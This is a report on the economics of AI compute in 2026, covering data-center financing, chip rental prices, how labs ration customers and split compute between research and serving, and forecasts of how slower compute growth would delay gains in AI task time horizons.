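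On the same assumptions, $800 billion of capex in 2026 requires about $320 billion of revenue a year. Industry-wide AI revenue reached an annualized $345 billion in October, 4.2 times as much as a year earlier, according to the research firm Exponential View, which Understanding AI cites. But this revenue also has to pay for investments made before 2026, and a further $1 trillion of capex in 2027 would require another $400 billion a year. Revenue would have to more than double by 2028, even if none of it went toward older equipment. That is much slower than its current growth, so the spending is not obviously reckless, but it leaves little room for revenue to level off.

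Companies may keep spending for a while even if returns disappoint. A cloud company that stops investing can lose its customers to rivals, so part of its capex is defensive. Chipmakers also have reasons to keep their customers buying, and Nvidia has promised financial support to other companies in the AI supply chain if they run into trouble. Some of the industry's demand therefore depends on its suppliers' money. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge.

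### Why investors pay in steps

If investors were sure that more compute would pay off, they could finance a thousandfold expansion at once. One economic model, GATE, implies that the world should already be investing $25 trillion in AI, which Epoch AI considers dubious. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centers in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to finance growth in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns from each stage before funding the next.

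When an investment is uncertain and hard to reverse, waiting for information has value, so an investor should usually demand more than a small expected profit before committing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this principle to companies adopting AI, and the principle applies equally to data centers.

For example, suppose a $100 billion project has an equal chance of being worth $180 billion or $60 billion. Building it all at once yields an average profit of $20 billion. If the investor can instead spend the first $10 billion on a pilot that reveals which outcome is coming, they can complete the project and make $80 billion in the good case, or stop and lose $10 billion in the bad case, which raises the average profit to $35 billion.

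Competition weakens the case for waiting. If the delay lets a rival take some customers and reduces the value of the good outcome to $150 billion, the staged plan also makes $20 billion on average, so it has no advantage. Investors may therefore accept bigger steps when labs are in a close race.

Longer projects slow this process because the evidence arrives later. If investors allow a tenfold increase at each stage and see the results after one year, investment can grow tenfold a year. If the results take two years, it can grow about 3.2-fold a year, and if they take three years, about 2.2-fold. Lead times lengthen as projects get larger, so each stage tends to take longer than the last.

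Epoch AI suggests that better tests of AI's economic value could give investors an answer before the final results are in. Investors can also watch cloud companies' sales, which were 55% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, the twelfth straight quarter of accelerating growth. Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow more than 40% a year in both 2027 and 2028, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). But much of today's revenue comes from equipment that companies ordered when they were spending less than half as much, so it isn't proof that the orders of 2026 will pay off.

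In practice the stages overlap. An analyst at Globlex Securities complained that Alphabet was asking investors to finance a spending program before they could see its return, yet the spending went ahead. Starting the next stage early makes compute grow faster but increases losses if demand falls short. Oracle expects its capex to peak in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years and fall in 2029, when it intends to pay for further growth without outside money.

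### How fast spending must rise

The amount of compute that companies buy depends on how much they spend and how much compute each dollar gets them:

growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. To quadruple the compute it buys every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, a company would need to multiply its spending by about 3.1 (4 ÷ 1.3) each year. If chips became 50% more cost-effective each year, spending would still have to grow about 2.7-fold annually. Shortages make this harder, because higher prices for scarce parts cancel some of the gain from better chips.

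OpenAI's plans match the formula. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. With chips providing 30% more compute per dollar, that buys about 3.9 times as much compute. If spending tripled again in both 2027 and 2028, it would reach $150 billion and then $450 billion, which is nine times OpenAI's current annualized revenue.

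A lab can grow faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but the industry as a whole cannot. If it spent $1 trillion in 2027 and wanted fourfold growth, it would need $2.7 trillion to $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $7 trillion to $9.5 trillion in 2029, or roughly 7% to 9% of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

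Current forecasts imply much slower growth than that. Bank of America expects hyperscalers' capex to reach as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, about 1.5 times the 2026 total, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). If chips provided 1.3 to 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, purchases of compute would grow 1.9- to 2.2-fold. That would be slower than the recent 2.5-fold growth, though analysts' forecasts could again be too low.

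Flat spending would not freeze the stock of compute. Suppose the stock is 10 units after growing 2.5-fold in a year, so that 6 of those units are new. From then on, companies spend the same amount every year, chips become 30% better value annually, and nobody retires old ones:

| Year | Compute bought | Total stock | Growth of stock | Stock if 2.5-fold growth had continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
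| Start | 6.0 | 10.0 | 2.5-fold | 10 |
| 1 | 7.8 | 17.8 | 1.8-fold | 25 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 27.9 | 1.6-fold | 63 |
| 3 | 13.2 | 41.1 | 1.5-fold | 156 |

If spending stayed flat for three years, the world would end up with about four times as much compute as at the start, compared with 16 times under the old trend. The growth rate would keep falling toward 30% a year, the rate at which chips improve. If companies halved their spending in the first year and held it there, the stock of compute would still grow 2.6-fold in three years. A plateau would therefore be a severe slowdown compared with recent years, but the labs would still have more compute every year.

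### Signs from the autumn of 2026

Investors gave mixed signals in the last months of 2026. The most encouraging was Anthropic's share offering in November, the largest ever, which raised $81 billion. It valued the company at $1.5 trillion, a little less than expected, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Some investors had been thinking of $2 trillion before they saw the company's finances in October. But the sale succeeded while unsettled markets were leading other companies to postpone theirs, as *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) noted. By December 4 the shares were trading 45% above the offer price.

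OpenAI was having more trouble. Its annualized revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). This was partly because customers responded coolly to GPT-6.2, its latest model. Understanding AI reported in mid-November that OpenAI's latest funding round had raised $11 billion of the $30 billion the company had hoped for. In early December OpenAI was still struggling to complete a $20 billion round, although it had lowered both the amount and the price. It also expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned.

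The news also hurt OpenAI's suppliers. On December 4, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12%. South Korea's main share index, which includes the big memory makers, dropped 5.2%, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. Nvidia had other problems that week, including a Senate hearing, so OpenAI's revenue explains only part of the fall.

Flat revenue at one lab is weak evidence about AI as a whole, because customers move between labs. In the third quarter, OpenAI's annualized revenue grew 50% while Anthropic's growth slowed. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to unpopular models and strong competition from OpenAI, and expects Anthropic to recover in the fourth quarter after a better release. When customers switch labs, they change which lab can afford more compute, but not the industry's total revenue.

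Figures on adoption are more worrying. Ramp, a payments company, tracks which AI services 85,000 of its customers buy. The share paying for Anthropic has barely grown since July, when it reached about 45%, and the share paying for OpenAI has been flat since mid-2025. So far, heavier use has made up for this. The same group of Anthropic customers was spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. Without many new customers, revenue growth depends on existing ones finding more and more work for AI to do. PYMNTS surveyed 180 executives at large American companies and found that none planned to cut their AI budgets and 73% expected to raise them, but the survey ended in July, before the autumn's doubts.

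Professional investors have become more cautious. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capex within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to spend more. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on the first trading day after its third-quarter results, while shares in Microsoft, which still covers its spending from its own operations, hardly moved. Some private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, are also choosing more carefully among data center deals.

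The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, called AI financing "complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. Share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures despite recent falls, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank also reported that little of the damage had spread across markets so far. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) had already warned in December 2025 that AI companies were borrowing more and that a fall in share prices could cause losses for lenders, but capex more than doubled over the following year. The Bank's warnings identify a real weakness but give little idea of when it will matter.

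These signs suggest that capital is becoming more expensive and investors more selective, but strong companies can still raise enormous sums. The most likely financial constraint before the end of 2029 is slower growth in spending, because repeated doubling soon requires implausible amounts even if AI remains profitable. A sudden stop is less likely, but nobody can rule it out while so much of the money is borrowed.

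### If the money stopped

The largest companies could continue spending heavily even if investors provided no new money. The five hyperscalers' operations generated about $199 billion in the third quarter, or 86% of what they spent on capex. Bank of America expects them to be in a similar position in 2027, with a shortfall of about $163 billion. If each company had to fund capex from its own operations, total capex would fall by somewhat more than these figures suggest, because Microsoft's spare cash would not help Oracle. But it would stay near its record level, closer to the flat spending in the table than to a halt.

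If investors stopped funding AI, it would probably be because they had lost faith in its profits. Shareholders would then want their money back rather than more data centers, so companies might choose to cut spending further. But existing contracts limit how quickly a company could do this. Alphabet alone still has to meet more than $1 trillion of purchase commitments, leases and other obligations.

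The leading labs would also have some time. OpenAI has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last nearly three years at its 2026 rate of spending, but much less if its compute bill keeps tripling. Anthropic held $131 billion in June, before its share offering. Smaller labs and companies that borrow to rent out chips would be in danger much sooner. If they failed, stronger companies could buy or rent their equipment cheaply. John Turner, a financial historian at Queen's University Belfast, calls such episodes "useful bubbles", because the railroads and networks remain after investors lose money on them. AI chips go out of date much faster than railroad tracks, so a buyer would have only a few years to benefit.

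If investment dried up, research could continue on existing compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of the next generation of training runs at $1 billion to $10 billion each, well within OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for a single year. But the fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow substantially, and further gains would depend more on better methods.

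The full effect of a funding stop on compute would be delayed. Data centers that are nearly complete would still open in the first year, but projects without financing would stop and suppliers would postpone new factories. Those factories take years to build, so a funding stop in 2027 could still limit chip supply in 2029, even if investors had changed their minds well before then.

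## Who gets the compute when there is not enough

The leading labs can keep getting more compute during a global shortage. When demand outgrows supply, some buyers pay more, some wait and some go without. In 2026, the shortage mostly affected smaller buyers and the labs' own customers.

### How much text the world's chips can produce

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second the world's newest chips could generate, and compared the result with demand. It counted only Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. There were about 3.4 million of these at the end of 2025, and they provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumed that they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model that anyone can download, in racks of 72 chips.

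A model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt at once, which is mostly a matter of calculation. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for every new token the chips must fetch the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory again. One fetch serves everyone whose requests are on the rack at that moment, so a fuller rack wastes less effort. If B users each send a prompt of 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, and the rack calculates and moves data at the same time, the batch takes whichever is longer:

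time in milliseconds = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

The first term is the time for calculation and the second is the time for moving data. With 100 users, moving data takes longer than calculation. The batch takes 919 milliseconds, and the rack generates about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, the two terms are equal, and the rack generates about 667,000 tokens a second. Beyond that point, adding users only makes everyone wait longer. Real systems are slower, so Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit 111 test runs and estimated about 400,000 tokens a second for a GB200 rack.

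All the racks together could then generate about 20 billion tokens a second. That total falls to 6 billion if each prompt has 25,000 tokens, which is typical for coding agents, and to 500 million if each has 128,000. Longer prompts need more calculation and fill memory with text that the chips must reread for every new token. The estimate varies by a factor of 40, depending on whether people mostly ask short questions or give agents long tasks.

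Demand is harder to measure. One estimate puts the traffic of all AI providers at about 5 billion tokens a second, including the text that models read, and the chips could handle that if most prompts were fairly short. Epoch AI also estimated that software engineers would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens of output a second if all those who use AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Apple or staff at Meta. With the longest prompts, the upper figure is eight times what the chips could supply. So the world probably had enough chips for chatbots, but perhaps not for agents.

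The growth rates are more worrying than the levels. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to capacity rises 2.9-fold each year. Demand that started at a tenth of capacity would overtake it in just over two years. Epoch AI acknowledges that capacity for long prompts could grow by up to 4.1-fold a year for a while, but that is still slower than demand. The tenfold figure is the weak point because it counts tokens from small and large models alike. If most of the growth came from small models, the need for compute grew more slowly than the token count.

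Customers can't use more tokens than chips produce, so demand can't stay above supply for long. Either prices rise until some buyers give up, or sellers limit how much each customer can use.

### Rising rents and long contracts

Chips in the rental market were rationed largely by price. In April 2026 an hour on a Blackwell chip cost $4.08, up 48% in two months, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. By the autumn, rents had risen 120% since January for the B200, a Blackwell chip, 160% for the older H200 and 35% for the H100. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* attributes these figures to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used data from the price tracker Ornn. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so the much steeper rise in its rent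 suggests that renters were paying mainly for memory.

List prices rose too. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates by 17% to 21% on October 1, bringing the price of renting an Nvidia B300 to $9.50 an hour, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. A start-up that rents by the hour has to pay such increases immediately or run fewer experiments.

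Large labs avoid most of this by reserving capacity years ahead. Anthropic has promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 GW, over two and a half times what OpenAI's data centers drew at the end of 2025. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the middle of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and it has added about $245 billion since, including leases. When demand exceeds its reserved capacity, the company rents more for short periods, usually at a higher price. Others can't rent the capacity a lab has reserved, so long-term contracts settle part of the distribution before a shortage begins.

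Compute also moves between the leading labs. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI had built for its own models, and part of Colossus 2. The price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The companies later enlarged the deal, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. A lab with more chips than its customers need can earn more by renting to a rival than by competing with it. But once the deal's initial periods expire in early 2027, either side can end it on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose a large block of compute within months.

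### Rationing customers

Labs mostly limited their customers' use instead of charging them more. In late March 2026, some of Claude's heaviest users exhausted their five-hour session limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Anthropic had changed how it counted usage so that subscribers reached their session limits faster on weekdays from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, although their weekly limits stayed the same. The company expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before, according to a notice quoted in Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude’s Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits*. It advised subscribers to run heavy jobs at other times, when more chips were free. Anthropic also stopped some outside tools from drawing on its flat-rate plans.

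Some customers at times lost service altogether. Programs that connect to Claude could not reach it for about 23 hours in the 90 days to April 8, an uptime of 98.95%. At the 99.99% that established cloud companies usually achieve, it would have been down for 13 minutes. The founder of Retool, a software platform, preferred Anthropic's model but moved to OpenAI because of the outages.

OpenAI was short of compute as well. Traffic from programs that connect to its models grew from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March. OpenAI announced it would close Sora, its video generator, partly to free compute for coding and business products. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, said the company was shelving other projects because it lacked the resources. Google restricted free access to its Gemini 3 model after demand surged in November 2025, as Tech Brew's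 *The great compute crunch* noted.

Lennart Heim traces the limits to the flat monthly subscription. Someone who uses AI ten times as heavily as average costs the provider roughly ten times as much, whereas equally heavy use of office software adds little cost. A $20 plan can therefore lose money on its busiest subscribers. Heim thinks labs preferred limits to higher prices so that everyone could still use the product. Limits also mainly affect the few people who cost the most, while a higher subscription price might drive away light users who cost very little. Heim expects prices to rise eventually, and some had already begun to. In April OpenAI switched business customers of Codex, its coding assistant, from charges per message to charges per token.

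A provider can also ration compute in a way that is harder to notice, by using less of it to answer customers. ChatGPT's default setting sends easy questions to a model that spends less time thinking, and Anthropic made a smaller model the default for some uses. Several weeks before the March limits, Anthropic had also lowered a default thinking setting in its coding tool.

Rationing can hurt the labs. If they buy too little capacity, their customers may leave for a competitor, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic also faces a lawsuit over having advertised its Max subscriptions as offering "5x or 20x more usage". In November, a US judge allowed key claims about that advertising to proceed and dismissed others, according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026).

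When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it gained more than 220,000 chips within a month. According to ITPro's *Anthropic is increasing Claude Code usage limits*, it doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool, stopped reducing them at peak hours, and raised one limit on new business customers from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute. This suggests that the limits reflected a real shortage and were not just a way to sell more expensive plans. The shortage continued, however, and Anthropic said in its October prospectus that demand still exceeded its available compute.

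### Whether the crunch will pass

In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans argues that the crunch is temporary. Companies are building at least a trillion dollars' worth of data centers, and models need less and less compute for the same work. Evans attributes the crunch of early 2026 to sudden success in a single use, software development, which employs relatively few people. He compares AI with mobile data about 15 years ago, when a surge in use overwhelmed the networks. Carriers added capacity and changed their prices, and traffic has since grown by several orders of magnitude.

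The shortage did not ease quickly in the following months, but this does not refute Evans, who was looking three to five years ahead. Nebius raised its prices in October, and SK Hynix expects memory to stay short until 2030. Evans also concedes that today's infrastructure could not support a similar success with hundreds of millions of daily users at any price, so one popular new use could absorb years of added capacity.

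Falling prices for AI services are weak evidence that the compute shortage is over. In September, Anthropic said its new Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40%, through both a lower price and better efficiency. Chip rents were still rising at the time. Customers can pay less per task even as compute gets more expensive, as long as each task uses much less compute.

Evans's larger claim is that frontier models will become a low-margin commodity, as mobile data did. If so, labs would have less money to outbid other buyers. That has not happened yet. Evans cites reports that providers keep 40% to 50% of revenue after the cost of running their models, but Anthropic kept about 85% in the first half of 2026, before payments to its sales partners. Part of that margin may come from scarcity, because a company with more customers than it can serve has little need to cut prices.

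### How much the leading labs hold

The largest users of frontier compute are not always its owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's September estimates of what each leading lab used at the end of 2025 appear below, with shares calculated from a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation:

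| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five labs together had about 38% of the world total, and OpenAI and Anthropic had 18% between them. The total is uncertain because chips wait weeks or months between sale and use. The estimate of 16 million is based on a delay of one quarter. With a delay of two quarters, only about 12 million would have been running, and the five labs' share would rise to about half.

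OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company disclosed its power capacity, and a separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gives nearly the same answer, 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure depends mainly on a memo from OpenAI to its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's chips may be cheaper or that much of its capacity arrived late in the year. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on how their parent companies divide their chips, which outsiders can only guess.

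Most of the remaining compute probably serves other purposes. About half of Google's goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses much of its own to choose the ads and posts that people see. Smaller AI developers, companies that run freely available models, and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics also need chips. A rich lab can still bid for this compute.

### When the headroom runs out

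A lab's share of world compute depends on how much faster it grows than everyone else:

share after t years = starting share × (lab growth ÷ world growth)^t

In Epoch AI's example from May, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles when (4/3)^t = 2, after about 2.4 years, and reaches 80% after about 4.8. The world's stock has since slowed to 2.6-fold growth, which brings both dates much closer:

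| Labs' growth per year | World's growth per year | Years to 40% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 4.8 | 9.7 |

Counting from the end of 2025, the two labs would reach 80% in late 2030 in the first case and in early 2029 in the second. The second date is earlier because the world's supply grows more slowly, so the labs use up everyone else's share sooner. In the third case, the labs' growth slows too, and they would take a decade to reach 80%.

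The two labs may not grow at the same rate. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's is growing about threefold. OpenAI forecasts that its data centers will reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its power draw would grow about 2.5-fold a year, and its computing power somewhat faster. So far both labs have had enough income to keep bidding for compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that their combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, although OpenAI's growth has since stalled.

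Other labs want the same chips. If all five leading labs quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total grew 2.6-fold, their combined share would rise from 38% to 80% in 1.7 years, or by the autumn of 2027. Their growth will probably start to slow well before they reach 80%. Google and Meta earn large sums from the chips behind their advertising, and cloud companies have other customers to keep. As the labs' share rises, the compute they still want belongs to owners who value it more, so its price rises.

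Once the labs can't increase their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. For that supply to grow faster, spending on chips and data centers would have to more than double every year, from a base of about $1 trillion. Otherwise, the shortage would slow the labs too, probably between 2027 and 2030, though they would still get more chips every month. Growth of 2.6-fold a year multiplies compute by about 7 over two years, compared with 16 for fourfold growth. A lab that wanted more compute for research would have to use some of what serves its customers.

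### Customers or research

Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said the company's teams meet often to divide up compute, and each explains what it would do with more. But there is a minimum for developing models that "we will not go below", even if customers become harder to serve, according to a transcript in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Rao also said the compute Anthropic's employees use to run its models could bring in billions of dollars if it went to customers instead. The company keeps it for staff because it helps them develop better models sooner.

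Executives have reason to tell investors that they put the frontier first, but Anthropic's accounts fit Rao's description. Its spending on compute rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026:

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |
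| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |

Of the additional $6.6 billion, only about a fifth went to serving paying customers, while at least 70% went to research and internal use. In the same months, Anthropic was imposing limits on its subscribers. Each dollar spent on serving customers brought in nearly $7 of revenue on average, so the company was giving up substantial income to protect its research, even if additional customers would have paid less than the average.

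Research got most of the new compute. Scarcity slowed the growth in service to customers, but they still got at least as much as before. Revenue grew 14-fold while serving costs grew only 2.3-fold, partly because newer models and software do more work with each chip.

OpenAI moved the other way. Research's share of its compute fell from more than half in 2024 to about half in 2025, as serving customers took a larger share. Even so, its research compute must have grown quickly. If research took 60% in 2024 and 50% of a total four times as large in 2025, it had 3.3 times as much compute as before. OpenAI wanted at least part of the compute freed by closing Sora for coding and business products, whose customers were worth more to the company, so the closure does not show that research won out over customers.

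The order of priority also changes with the timescale. From one hour to the next, research often gives way to customers, as when Anthropic paused training on Amazon's chips in the morning so that customers could use them. A training run can resume at night, but a customer who gets no answer may go elsewhere. The evidence from Anthropic suggests that, over a year, research comes first. Rao's reason is that businesses will pay a great deal for the best available model, so a lab that fell behind would soon lose its customers.

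Labs have kept this priority while revenue rose rapidly, but a lab in financial trouble might not. If customers were still waiting for service, moving compute to them would be the quickest way to raise cash for contracts the lab can't cancel. If demand had weakened, the lab would have few customers to move compute to, and the chips it had ordered for them would stand idle or go to research. Development could then speed up for a year or so before the lack of revenue reduced the lab's next chip order.

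## How much slower compute growth would slow capabilities

If the leading labs can no longer take chips from other buyers, their compute will grow about as fast as the world's total compute, perhaps 2.6-fold a year instead of fourfold. Their models would then improve more slowly. The size of the slowdown depends on how much of the past improvement came from better methods, and on whether those methods required growing amounts of compute.

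### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute. Suppose new methods let a lab match last year's model with a third of the compute, and the lab also trains on four times as much compute as last year. The result is as good as the old methods would have produced with 12 times as much. This product is called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic multiplier

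Nobody knows precisely how fast the multiplier grows. Published estimates for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error margins. Epoch AI's best guess for all of training is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Three well-known estimates cluster around three- to fourfold a year, but this agreement can mislead. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, two of them concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

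### The time-horizon model

To estimate a slowdown, researchers also need a measure of capability. Many use the time horizon, which METR, a group that tests AI models, introduced in 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. The tasks mostly involve software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures task difficulty, and that AI agents usually finish much faster than people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-4, from 2023, at 4 minutes, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours.

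From 2019 to 2025 the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of how the two are connected. They start by assuming that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C times the algorithmic multiplier A:

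Y = F(A × C)

They then assume that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute E, the compute that researchers use to try out ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the multiplier's growth rate is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. More experiments raise that rate, while every past improvement lowers it. The rate can hold steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means:

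growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth here means the rate of increase of the logarithm, so fourfold growth is twice as fast as twofold growth. Now let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The time horizon then grows as follows:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

If a lab keeps training and experiments in a fixed proportion, both grow at the same rate as its total research compute, and the equation becomes:

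growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Compute and the time horizon have both grown at roughly constant rates, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant too. If so, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. They put γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, if compute quadruples each year, the time horizon grows 3.4-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. If compute only doubled each year, the time horizon would double about every 14 months.

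Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on two families of freely available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. If γ is constant, the time horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the groups of data points, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its compute, although the lines flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

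The test provides modest support because most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. It also does not measure whether experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, the more disputed assumption.

### The forecast delays

Whitfill and colleagues then put OpenAI's spending plans from 2025 into the model, under which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterward. In the model, AI can complete tasks that take a person a month with a 50% success rate by 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. It reaches an 80% success rate seven years later than on the old trend. The stricter standard matters because, as METR (2026) notes, some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

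Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 arrives one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 arrives four years late. The delays are also longer if each increase in compute helps less than the one before, which the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data might indicate. In that version of the forecast, AI can do tasks that take a person a week seven years late instead of two.

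The model leaves out human researchers, but adding them changes little. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Leaving out AI labor in research matters more, because progress could stop depending on compute growth if agents found improvements without needing many more experiments.

The time horizon has already grown faster than the model predicts. METR's current data give a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, according to Metavert. With the values above, that would have required compute to grow about ninefold a year, but OpenAI's grew only about fourfold. Something else must have contributed, or the measurements exaggerate the speedup. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the others. It also considers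 any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable and has not published figures for many newer models, so its data are not enough to tell whether the faster trend lasted through 2026.

### OpenAI's plans since the forecast

OpenAI's spending plans have risen sharply since Whitfill and colleagues used them:

| Date of plan | Planned spending through 2030 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $350 billion | Rented servers |
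| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Compute |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | Compute and infrastructure |

The first figure comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI plans $100 billion in extra spending on reserve servers*, and the other two come from Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan cautions that the categories may differ, so part of the increase may come from different definitions.

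Even a real increase of this size would shorten the delays only moderately. The July total is about 2.4 times the original one. If OpenAI bought 2.4 times as much compute in every year, it would reach any given amount about eight months sooner while its compute was growing fourfold a year, and 15 months sooner if growth had fallen to twofold. In the model, the delays depend most on how long fast growth lasts.

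Compute has kept growing rapidly so far, with OpenAI buying nearly four times as much in 2026 as in 2025, in line with the forecast. But the slowdown could begin before 2028. Early in 2026, OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training that year and about $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. If chips provide 30% more compute per dollar each year, the 2027 budget would buy about 2.6 times as much training compute as the 2026 budget. OpenAI may have increased the 2027 figure since, but it also has to fund that spending. It expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027 but still plans to use up $40 billion of cash that year, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

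### Whether better methods can replace compute

Whitfill and colleagues' delays depend heavily on the assumption that algorithmic progress slows along with compute. If methods kept improving at the old pace regardless, a compute slowdown would do much less. The table uses the same values as before and shows how long the time horizon would take to double in each case:

| Growth in research compute per year | Doubling time if methods depend on compute | Doubling time if methods improve at the old pace |
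|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2.6-fold | 10 months | 8 months |
| 2-fold | 14 months | 9 months |
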